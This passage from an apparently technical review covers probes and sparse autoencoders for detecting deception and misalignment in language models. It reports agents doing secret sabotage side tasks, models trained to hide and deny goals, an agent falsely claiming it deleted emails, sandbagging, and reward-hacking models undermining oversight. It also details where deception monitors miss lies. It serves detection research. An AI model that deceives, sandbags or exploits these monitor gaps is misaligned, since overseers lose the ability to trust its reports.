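| Stories with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

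All four earlier probes in the table ranked false answers that followed instructions above true answers that broke them. The paper's own probe, in the last row, was also trained on questions where the model was told to give the wrong answer, so obeying meant answering falsely. Its perfect score on the formatting test isn't surprising, because the training data was designed to keep the probe from confusing obedience with truth. Its 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, because the training data contained no role-played characters.

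Some of these results depend on the definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Someone who thinks that an actor isn't lying might prefer a probe that doesn't flag role-play. The auditor has to choose a definition before the test, since it determines which scores count as errors.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a more extreme reversal. Probes trained only on compliant contexts had an AUROC near zero at the final layer in the later test, which means that the template separated the answers almost perfectly but with the wrong sign. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The mixed training data removed the ambiguity, even for a model that had learned to give false answers because training rewarded them.

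### When a template transfers to another kind of lie

Ying and colleagues trained probes separately on five kinds of true and false claims: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. Almost all failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the datasets shared a direction that the narrower training sets had not revealed.

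The angle between templates explains most of this pattern. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, Ying and colleagues calculate:

w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

If w_B is the matched filter for the test data, Σ⁻¹μ, this reduces to the fraction of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio that w_A retains. The same cosine, measured after whitening, determined how much signal-to-noise ratio a wrong template loses. The match isn't exact, because the paper's Σ includes the difference between true and false answers as well as the noise. This cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while the ordinary cosine, which ignores the noise, accounted for 56%.

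The calculation needs a probe trained on the target kind of deception, so the angle is unknown when the kind of deception is unknown. An auditor who already had such a probe would use it directly.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find a better template without such examples. They trained a probe on role-play lies in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. The model had to report on its insider trades in the first and confirm or deny them in the second. The third covered sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They then restricted the probe to a few of the 100 directions in which the training activations varied most.

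| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, confirm | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | little change | 0.662 |
| Trained on the test dataset's own kind of lie | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

For the middle row, a language model read the examples at both ends of each direction and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. It selected 19 directions without seeing the test datasets. A search that used labelled test examples reached about 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging with only 8 to 15 directions, whose weights were still learned from role-play. The role-play data therefore contained the useful directions, but the original probe gave more weight to features specific to role-play. Choosing directions by their descriptions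 closed most of the gap for the reports but only a quarter of it for sandbagging.

Some templates generalize much more widely. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. Changing how the researchers elicited the lie lowered the average AUROC to 0.873. Translation may have so little effect because it changes the words but not the kind of lie.

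*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) counted how many directions separate deceptive from honest answers by training a probe, removing its direction from the activations, training another on what remained, and repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for two larger ones. The number of rounds can exceed the number of separate signals. When the noise is uneven, the weights Σ⁻¹μ point in a different direction from the shift μ, so removing the weights' direction leaves part of the same shift for the next probe to detect.

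### More data and larger probes

If narrow training data produces narrow templates, broader data should help. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) is the largest test of this idea so far, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Each transcript is either honest or contains a statement that contradicts something earlier in the text or a well-known fact. The labels therefore don't depend on which model produced the transcript, so the researchers could train probes on nine models with the same data.

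They compared four designs. Two of them average the results of separate probes at several layers, one using linear probes and the other using small neural networks. The other two read many tokens and layers at once. One, EFC, summarises how the activations vary together across tokens, and the other is a small transformer.

In the main tests, the researchers gave AI agents an ordinary task and told them to carry out a harmful side task in secret. After each action, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured how much the probe's score changed between the replies "Yes" and "No". Taking the difference cancels anything about the transcript that raises both scores equally. The negative examples included earlier steps from the same sabotage runs, before the agent had done anything wrong, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising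 the secret instructions.

The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The best language models that read the agent's actions, but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. These differences are small, but at a 1% false positive rate one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor on the largest Qwen model. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

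These results are the strongest evidence that a general template can work outside its training set. The comparison is somewhat generous for two reasons. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each cut-off on the same steps they used to measure detection. On BashArena, they also had to narrow the broad probe's hypothesis to a question about "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions produced false positives in long runs.

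They also tested denials that no reader could judge from the text. Researchers had trained eight versions of a model to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, so the same denial was a lie from the version with that goal and honest from another. Probes separated the lies from the honest denials with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. But asking the model whether it had been truthful, and measuring how strongly it favoured admitting that it had not, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe.

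One of the eight versions had the goal of promoting a fictional company, but only to business customers. When it falsely denied this goal to those customers, the probe caught 94% of the denials at a 2% false positive rate. The probe caught only 2% of the same model's denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that context. Whatever the reason, an auditor who questioned the model as a free user would have learned almost nothing from the probe.

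### A high AUROC can hide poor detection

A monitor for everyday use needs a strict cut-off because nearly all the answers it scores will be honest. AUROC averages over every cut-off, including many that nobody would use.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show how large the gap can be. They gave agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and added pressure such as a conflicting order or a limit on searches. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its search limit before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted them all. A language model compared each agent's reports with what had happened and labelled the deceptive ones.

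The researchers trained a probe to detect explicit false claims and tested it on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs, where its AUROC was 0.979. The table compares its detection rates with the rates this AUROC would imply if the scores of the two groups followed bell curves of equal width.

| False positive rate | Deceptive runs detected | Expected from bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 71% |
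| 2% | 56.8% | 79% |
| 5% | 100% | 89% |

At the 1% cut-off, the probe caught only seven of the 37 deceptive runs. The bell-curve prediction fails because a few honest turns score as highly as most lies. With so few deceptive runs, the detection rates are also imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the 56.8% detection rate runs from about 41% to 71%.

The false positive rate is per turn, while the detection rate is per run, and a run averages 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag 15% of honest runs. The real figure is probably much lower. If the AUROC of 0.979 compares whole runs, a cut-off that catches only 18.9% of deceptive runs can flag at most 2.6% of honest ones, because a higher rate would make the AUROC lower than 0.979. In that case, the false alarms must cluster in a small number of runs.

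The researchers also trained this probe on activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rather than from the agent that deceived. They replayed each transcript through GLM-4.7-Flash, so the probe can detect deception only if that model represents signs of it while processing the text.

In an even sharper contrast, Al Zami and colleagues' probe with an AUROC of 0.936 caught none of the 139 lies at a cut-off that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. It ranked most of the lies above honest answers to the same kind of question, but all of them scored below the top 1% of ordinary answers, so a cut-off set on one kind of conversation may be useless in another.

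The ranking itself was less impressive than it looked, because most of the lies were statements such as "I do not know the answer". A rule that only checked whether the reply denied knowledge had an AUROC of 0.916, and the top 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.926. The probe scored 0.779 when the researchers compared only lies and honest denials with identical wording.

Setting a separate cut-off for each dataset, so that it flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers, helped only partly. On four models, none of the six detectors tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies.

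### Monitoring for rare deception

Suppose a probe does slightly better than that and catches half of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. A company uses it to monitor a model that deceives in one answer out of 1,000. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe catches 50. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest answers, or 999. Only 50 of the 1,049 alarms, about 5%, are true.

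This follows from the earlier rule for prior odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that an answer is deceptive by 50 (0.5/0.01), but those odds start at 1 to 999.

| Deceptive answers caught | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50 | 999 | 5% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 50 | 50 | 50% |

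Catching every deceptive answer would only double the share of alarms that are true. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but a very low false-alarm rate is hard to measure. At a rate of 0.05%, an auditor would need 20,000 honest answers to see about ten false alarms. Even a probe that raised no false alarms on AgentDecept's 295 honest runs could have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to 1%.

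A second check can make the alarms useful. If another monitor has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, requiring both to agree leaves 25 true alarms and about ten false ones, so 71% are true. However, this misses half of the lies the probe caught. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since a fictional story might set off both monitors. A practical arrangement is to have the probe choose the 1% of answers for a person or a slower model to read. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes partly because they take little compute, but warn that false positives may still be a challenge in real deployments.

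The company might count alarms instead of judging single answers. An honest model would produce about 1,000 alarms in 100,000 answers, with a standard deviation of about 31. The deceptive one would produce about 1,049, or 1.6 standard deviations more. Detecting this difference with 80% power would take roughly 260,000 answers. It would also require knowing the false positive rate almost exactly, because a change in users' questions that raised the rate from 1% to 1.05% would cause about the same increase in alarms.

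Yet a few labelled answers of each kind would be enough to show that this probe scores deceptive answers higher. Such a test is different because the auditor chooses the situation and knows which answers are deceptive. Under pressure in AgentDecept, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived in 25% of the runs that the judge could decide. At that rate, 94% of alarms from the same hypothetical probe would be true. Claude Opus 5 didn't deceive in any of its 472 decided runs, so nearly every alarm for that model would be false.

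## Searching for unknown concepts with sparse autoencoders

An auditor can't train a probe for a kind of fault that nobody has thought of, but can search the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without any examples of the fault. Searching these features takes far less data than searching every direction in activation space, provided that one of them has a direction close to the fault's.

### How an SAE builds its list

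An SAE has two parts. The encoder converts an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to approximate the original vector:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrices W and the vectors b are learned values, and σ sets negative strengths to zero. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual training objective, which is to minimise this sum over a large sample of text:

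‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features, often by the sum of their strengths, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some designs instead keep only the k largest strengths for each input.

The objective contains no term for deception or any other concept. Researchers hope that concepts will emerge anyway, because a single passage involves only a few of the many concepts a model represents, and giving each concept its own feature is a compact way to describe the passage.

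The same objective can leave concepts out. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length a to the activations and doesn't overlap with anything else. Representing it with strength f gives a loss of (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, the best strength is zero, and the concept disappears from the reconstruction however much it matters to the model's behaviour. Rare concepts can also be left out, because a feature active on a fraction p of tokens can reduce the average error by at most p·a². A dictionary of limited size is therefore more likely to represent common concepts than a fault that appears on one token in a million.

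### Labelling and ranking the features

A dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten texts that activated a feature strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and asked for a concept that distinguished the two groups. They generated three labels for each feature. A second model then checked 200 texts for each proposed concept, and the researchers kept the label that best matched the feature's activity.

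The auditor also has to shorten the list. If the answers have labels such as "honest" and "deceptive", the auditor can rank features by how much their average strength differs between the groups, or fit a regression that predicts the label while forcing most features' weights to zero. If the auditor has two versions of a model, such as before and after some extra training, they can rank features by how much their average strength changed, which doesn't require labelled answers.

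### Where errors enter the search

The dictionary may lack the concept altogether. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They added features from a 1,536-feature dictionary one at a time to a 768-feature dictionary. If a feature improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it contained information missing from the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 features, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size they trained, 98,304 features.

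A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features that make them up. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial activations from features they had chosen. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, even though the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

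Larger dictionaries can also divide a concept among several features or merge it with others. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, but each description uses two. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours it even though it has no separate feature for "blue". In a real SAE, Leask and colleagues found that a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany.

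Splitting a concept across several features makes it harder to find. Suppose a feature is active in 30% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones. Testing 32,768 features with a Bonferroni correction requires roughly 230 answers of each kind to detect it with 80% power. If the dictionary instead contains three narrower features, each active in a third of those cases, detecting a particular one requires about 830 answers of each kind, and detecting at least one of the three requires about 550.

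Even when the right feature exists, its label can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, did so with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

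Movva and colleagues derive a limit on how much a poor label can matter. Let S be the difference in an outcome, scaled from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a concept, or between texts that do and don't activate a feature. Then:

|S(label) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − m) / c

Here m measures how well the label fits. It is the lower of two proportions: how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the feature is active. The term c is the lower of the share of texts without the concept and the share in which the feature is inactive, so it is close to 1 for rare concepts. If a feature has a difference of 0.30, m is 0.8 and c is 0.95, the concept named in the label has a difference of at least 0.09. If m falls to 0.7, the formula no longer guarantees any difference, so a feature with a large difference can still produce a worthless hypothesis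 if its label fits only moderately well.

A sensible label is also weak evidence that a feature corresponds to something the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with either the feature directions or their activation patterns fixed at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Ranking a long list adds selection effects, since some items can rank high by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) addresses this by testing SAE-generated hypotheses with statistical methods designed for many hypotheses at once.

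### Tests on known concepts

If SAE features correspond to a model's concepts, they should detect concepts researchers already have in mind well. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on a front page. For each dataset, they took the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a probe only on those features. The competing methods, including ordinary logistic regression, used the raw activations of the same model, Gemma 2 9B.

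The researchers tested whether SAEs added anything to an existing toolkit. For each dataset, they picked the best method using validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

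SAEs didn't produce a meaningful average gain in harder conditions either. The researchers reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. They also changed the test data for eight datasets, for instance by translating it. Ordinary logistic regression often outperformed the SAE probe on the changed data.

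An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found a small advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline could explain it. Their own SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token of each text. Letting the SAE probes use every token raised this to 19.6%, but giving the baselines a good way to use every token lowered it to 8.7%.

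Newer SAEs haven't changed these results much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports only marginal improvements over earlier SAEs on the same 113 datasets. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), SAE features never did better than raw activations. A slower method, which works out the active features separately for each input, beat raw activations on six of eight datasets, but its average gain over all eight was only 0.2 percentage points. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data with known features and scored detectors by F1, which falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. Ordinary probes scored 0.974 and the best SAE about 0.88. The comparison favoured the probes, which were trained on two million labelled activations and had to detect only the 4,096 most common features.

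In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detectors for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from the automatic labels of the SAE's features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, they generated 144 labelled training texts, half of which contained the concept.

| Detector | What the labelled texts were used for | Average AUROC |
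|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Learning a direction | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Learning a direction | 0.940 |
| Best-scoring SAE feature | Choosing a feature | 0.917 |
| Word counts | Learning a weight for each word | 0.914 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | Nothing | 0.695 |

Choosing SAE features using labelled texts, rather than their automatic labels, closed about 90% of the gap between SAE features and the difference of means. The dictionary therefore usually contained a good direction for the concept, but choosing by label selected the wrong one. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

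If the scores followed bell curves, a test using the feature with the matching label would need about nine times as much data as one using the difference of means. A test using the best-scoring feature would need only 1.3 times as much. These figures may not carry over to deception. Counting words gave an AUROC of 0.914, so many of the 500 concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary. A lie may use the same words as an honest answer.

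### Why labelled examples win when the concept is known

An SAE calculates its features from the activations, so the features can't contain more information about a concept than the activations do. They usually contain less, because the reconstruction is imperfect.

Probes and SAEs also have different training objectives. A probe is trained to separate two classes, so it can use a weak signal if there is little noise in the same direction. SAE training favors features that account for a lot of the variation in the activations. A deception signal could account for little of that variation and still separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly.

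Fitting 16 weights takes less data than fitting thousands, which should help SAE probes when there are very few examples. But the researchers first had to choose those 16 features from a dictionary of at least 16,000, using the same few examples. With only five texts in each class, many irrelevant features will differ between the classes by chance as much as the relevant one does. The search can therefore cancel out the benefit of fitting fewer weights.

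### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these tests don't measure what SAEs are good for. In a detection test, the concept is an input the researcher chooses, such as dogs when testing whether a text mentions them, while in discovery it is the output, as when a researcher asks which concepts predict that a headline will attract clicks. "Unknown" here means that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept answers the question, though the concept itself may be a familiar one, such as surprise.

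They also argue that a feature's unreliability matters less in discovery. Suppose an SAE search suggests that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. Researchers can then label the headlines for surprise and test the idea without the SAE. A feature that activates on only half of the surprised headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still lead researchers to the right hypothesis.

Checking the SAE's suggestions can eliminate false leads, but it can't reveal a concept that the dictionary left out. In a safety audit, such an omission may be a more serious error than a false lead.

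Researchers can also use an ordinary probe to discover unknown concepts if they have two labelled groups to compare. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated AI-written from human-written text with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. They later found the same flaw in the dataset by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. They acknowledge that an SAE has the advantage of being able to separate several independent differences, which a probe combines into one direction.

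Peng and colleagues point to increasingly positive results for SAEs on known concepts, especially when cost matters. A later example concerns steering, which means changing a model's activations to bring a concept into its answers. On AxBench's two-point scale, SAE steering scored 0.165, compared with 0.615 for LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute) and 0.894 for simply asking for the concept in the prompt. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) labelled features using the topic tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these features came close to LoRA, though prompting still did better. The researchers tested only the best-matched features that had also passed a filter for steering ability, so the result doesn't show how well a typical feature would do.

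### Headlines and congressional speeches

The main evidence for discovery comes from an earlier study by Movva and colleagues, which has the same five authors as the position paper. One of its datasets came from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. The researchers trained a small SAE of about 1,000 features on numerical representations of the text. They selected 20 features that predicted which headline got more clicks, and had GPT-4o label them.

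They then tested the 20 labels on 4,400 headline pairs that the search hadn't used. A language model marked which headlines contained each concept, and the researchers entered all 20 concepts into one regression with a Bonferroni correction. This step didn't use the SAE, so it tested the labels themselves.

They repeated the procedure with restaurant reviews and speeches from the US Congress, and compared it with a topic model and two methods based on language models.

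| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches | Total significant, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam (neural network with labelled units) | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic (topic model) | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC (language model proposes hypotheses) | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked tended to get more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question tended to get fewer. Most of the 45 associations are probably real, but they are weak. Individual headline concepts had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, and the full set of 20 reached 0.69. Random assignment shows that the choice of headline affected clicks, but not that the concept in the label was responsible, because headlines differ in many ways.

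The search also found patterns that earlier work had missed. A previous study of congressional speeches had listed 300 phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats, which predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. The SAE method proposed 100 hypotheses about the same speeches, of which 33 were significant, and adding these raised the AUROC to 0.74. After the researchers controlled for the phrases, 28 of the 33 remained significant. For example, the earlier list had "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, while the SAE hypothesis was that the speaker criticises oil companies.

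These searches were still more constrained than an open-ended audit. The researchers didn't know which concepts mattered, but they knew which outcome they wanted to explain and had thousands of labelled examples of it. An auditor who asks whether anything is wrong with a model has no labelled outcome, such as clicks, to predict.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Comparing two models can substitute for a labelled outcome. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAE features to compare text from different models and found, for example, that requests for more context were much more common in Grok-4's responses than in GPT-5's. OpenAI researchers applied the same idea to a model's internals in a case that matters for safety.

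*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank.

To find out what the training had changed, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They then ran the original model and nine versions trained on bad advice or insecure code on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased and kept 1,000 candidates.

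An increase could be a side effect of the training, so the researchers added each candidate's direction to the original model's activations and measured how often its answers became misaligned. For the most promising candidates, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect. Subtracting these directions from the misaligned models' activations made their answers less misaligned.

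The most powerful of the ten features ranked tenth in the original list, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. The size of the increase therefore worked well for discarding most of the 2.1 million features, but it did not reliably show which of the remaining ones caused the behaviour.

The researchers interpreted the top feature by looking at the texts that activated it most, which were mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. They called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features activated on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate morally questionable characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened this imitation along with the other behaviour that goes with it.

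Choosing the ten strongest of 1,000 features probably exaggerates their effects somewhat. But the toxic persona feature was also informative in situations not used to select it. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, its activation rose substantially even though the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

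Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy audit. They already knew about the bad behaviour, had prompts that produced it and could grade it automatically. They could also compare the model before and after a short period of narrow training, so the relevant features were likely to be among those that changed most.

They therefore repeated the ranking without the 44 prompts, using only the text from the fine-tuning datasets. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. An auditor who knew nothing about the misalignment could plausibly have noticed these features by reading 100 descriptions. Confirming that the features caused harm would have been harder, because the intervention test needs a known behaviour to measure. The researchers say they don't know how well the test would work without one.

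Training on bad car advice also activates features related to cars. A later paper, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), removes many of these by comparing the misaligned model with one trained on harmless examples from the same subject. It then keeps the 200 features per subject with the largest increases and narrows them down by hand using their descriptions. This last step reintroduces human judgement, which is hard to include in a calculation of error rates.

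*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) moves from discovery to confirmation. It identifies a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model is trained, then compares their effects with those of random sets of the same size. The comparison therefore tests a specific hypothesis about those models.

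## What a confirming test has to rule out

Testing a specific hypothesis takes little data, but a positive result is weak evidence if almost any directions would pass the test. Comparing the persona directions with random ones checks for this.

In the best-known example of such a test, neuroscientists in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. This happened because the analysis tested many places without correcting for their number, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts.

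The equivalent for interpretability is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper lists studies in which probes, SAEs, circuit searches and saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced the output) gave plausible explanations of such networks.

Correcting for the number of tests removes some of these false findings, but it doesn't help when a probe on a network with random weights beats guessing by a wide margin. Different words still produce different activations in such a network, so a probe can learn which words are common in negative film reviews even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

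### The Monte Carlo test

The paper proposes comparing the trained network with null models instead of with guessing. The test has four steps:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well the resulting explanation fits. For a probe, this could be its accuracy on new sentences.
2. Create B null models, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights B times.
3. Repeat the whole method on each null model, including training a new probe, and record the score.
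4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were no different from the B null models, its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so its probability of finishing in the top k would be k/(B + 1). If three of 100 null models match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

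This reasoning holds for any number of null models, but the smallest possible p-value with B null models is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 null models and 0.0099 for 100. An auditor who tests 12 layers at the 0.05 level with a Bonferroni correction needs at least 239 null models before any layer can pass.

The researchers first applied the test to sentiment probes on BERT, an older Google language model. They trained a probe at each layer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using cross-validation, and repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained model beat guessing at every layer, with large effects, but they were not significantly better than the probes on the random networks at any layer.

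BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Each activation vector has 768 entries and each probe learned from only 900 sentences at a time, so errors in the learned weights could hide a moderate difference. The gap between the trained and random networks also tended to grow in the later layers.

In a second experiment, probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. The middle layers did beat the random networks, but by much less than they beat guessing. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the identity of the word, which survives a pass through random layers.

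The third experiment used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better in the last few. An auditor who compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed geographical information to the layers when most of it was already in the embeddings.

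A stricter baseline can cancel much of the statistical advantage of testing a specific hypothesis. Suppose a probe classifies 70% of sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 66% for probes on random networks. The probe beats guessing by 20 percentage points but beats the random networks by only 4, and detecting the smaller margin with the same power takes roughly 25 times as many sentences. By comparison, searching 32,768 features instead of testing one takes about five times the data. More sentences also don't remove the differences among the random networks.

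### Choosing the null model

A low p-value shows only that the trained network beats the null models the auditor chose. The table lists the paper's main null models and what each can rule out.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a low p-value rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The probe found only a chance pattern |
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | Any network with this design would score as well |
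| Trained embeddings, random layers | The vector for each token | All the information came from the embeddings |
| One block of layers with random weights | The rest of the trained network | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | A random direction would do as well |
| An earlier training checkpoint | Everything the network had learned by then | The network already had the mechanism at that point |

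Random rotations can test a direction that the auditor fixed beforehand, but not a method that trains a new linear probe each time, because the probe would learn the rotated direction and score about the same.

An auditor who suspects that fine-tuning introduced a fault might compare the fine-tuned model with the model from before fine-tuning. This is a good comparison, but there is only one such earlier model, and with B = 1 the p-value can't fall below 0.5. The auditor can still estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the two models by resampling the prompts.

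According to the paper, beating a random network is a low bar. Some of the deception probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested seemed to detect role-play instead of lies, and a probe like that could still beat a random network.

### Information that is present but unused

Even a probe that beats every suitable null model shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model might not use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that probes can detect properties a network inherits from its embeddings but never uses.

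The evidence required depends on the claim. A monitor needs only a signal that reliably accompanies deception, even if the signal has no effect on the answer. An auditor who says that a direction causes the deception, or that removing the direction would make the model honest, has to show that the model uses it.

To rule out that a component is merely correlated with the model's answers, the auditor has to intervene on it. The auditor can remove the component's activations, replace them with those from another input, or add a direction to them, and then check whether the answers change as the hypothesis predicts. For the sentence about Turkey in the study by Guo and colleagues, the feature with the strongest association had almost no effect on the answer.

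Interventions can mislead too. When researchers remove a component that a network uses, other components sometimes compensate, so the output barely changes and the component looks unimportant. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that replacing activations can also make an irrelevant component look important, because the new activations may be unlike anything the network normally produces. They add that the ranking of components can depend on whether researchers measure the output in probabilities or in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They recommend trying several kinds of prompt and reporting how much the result varies.

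### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of a harder problem. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B. It outputs 1 if either component is 1, so the output always equals X. A researcher tests a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking whether the output stays the same.

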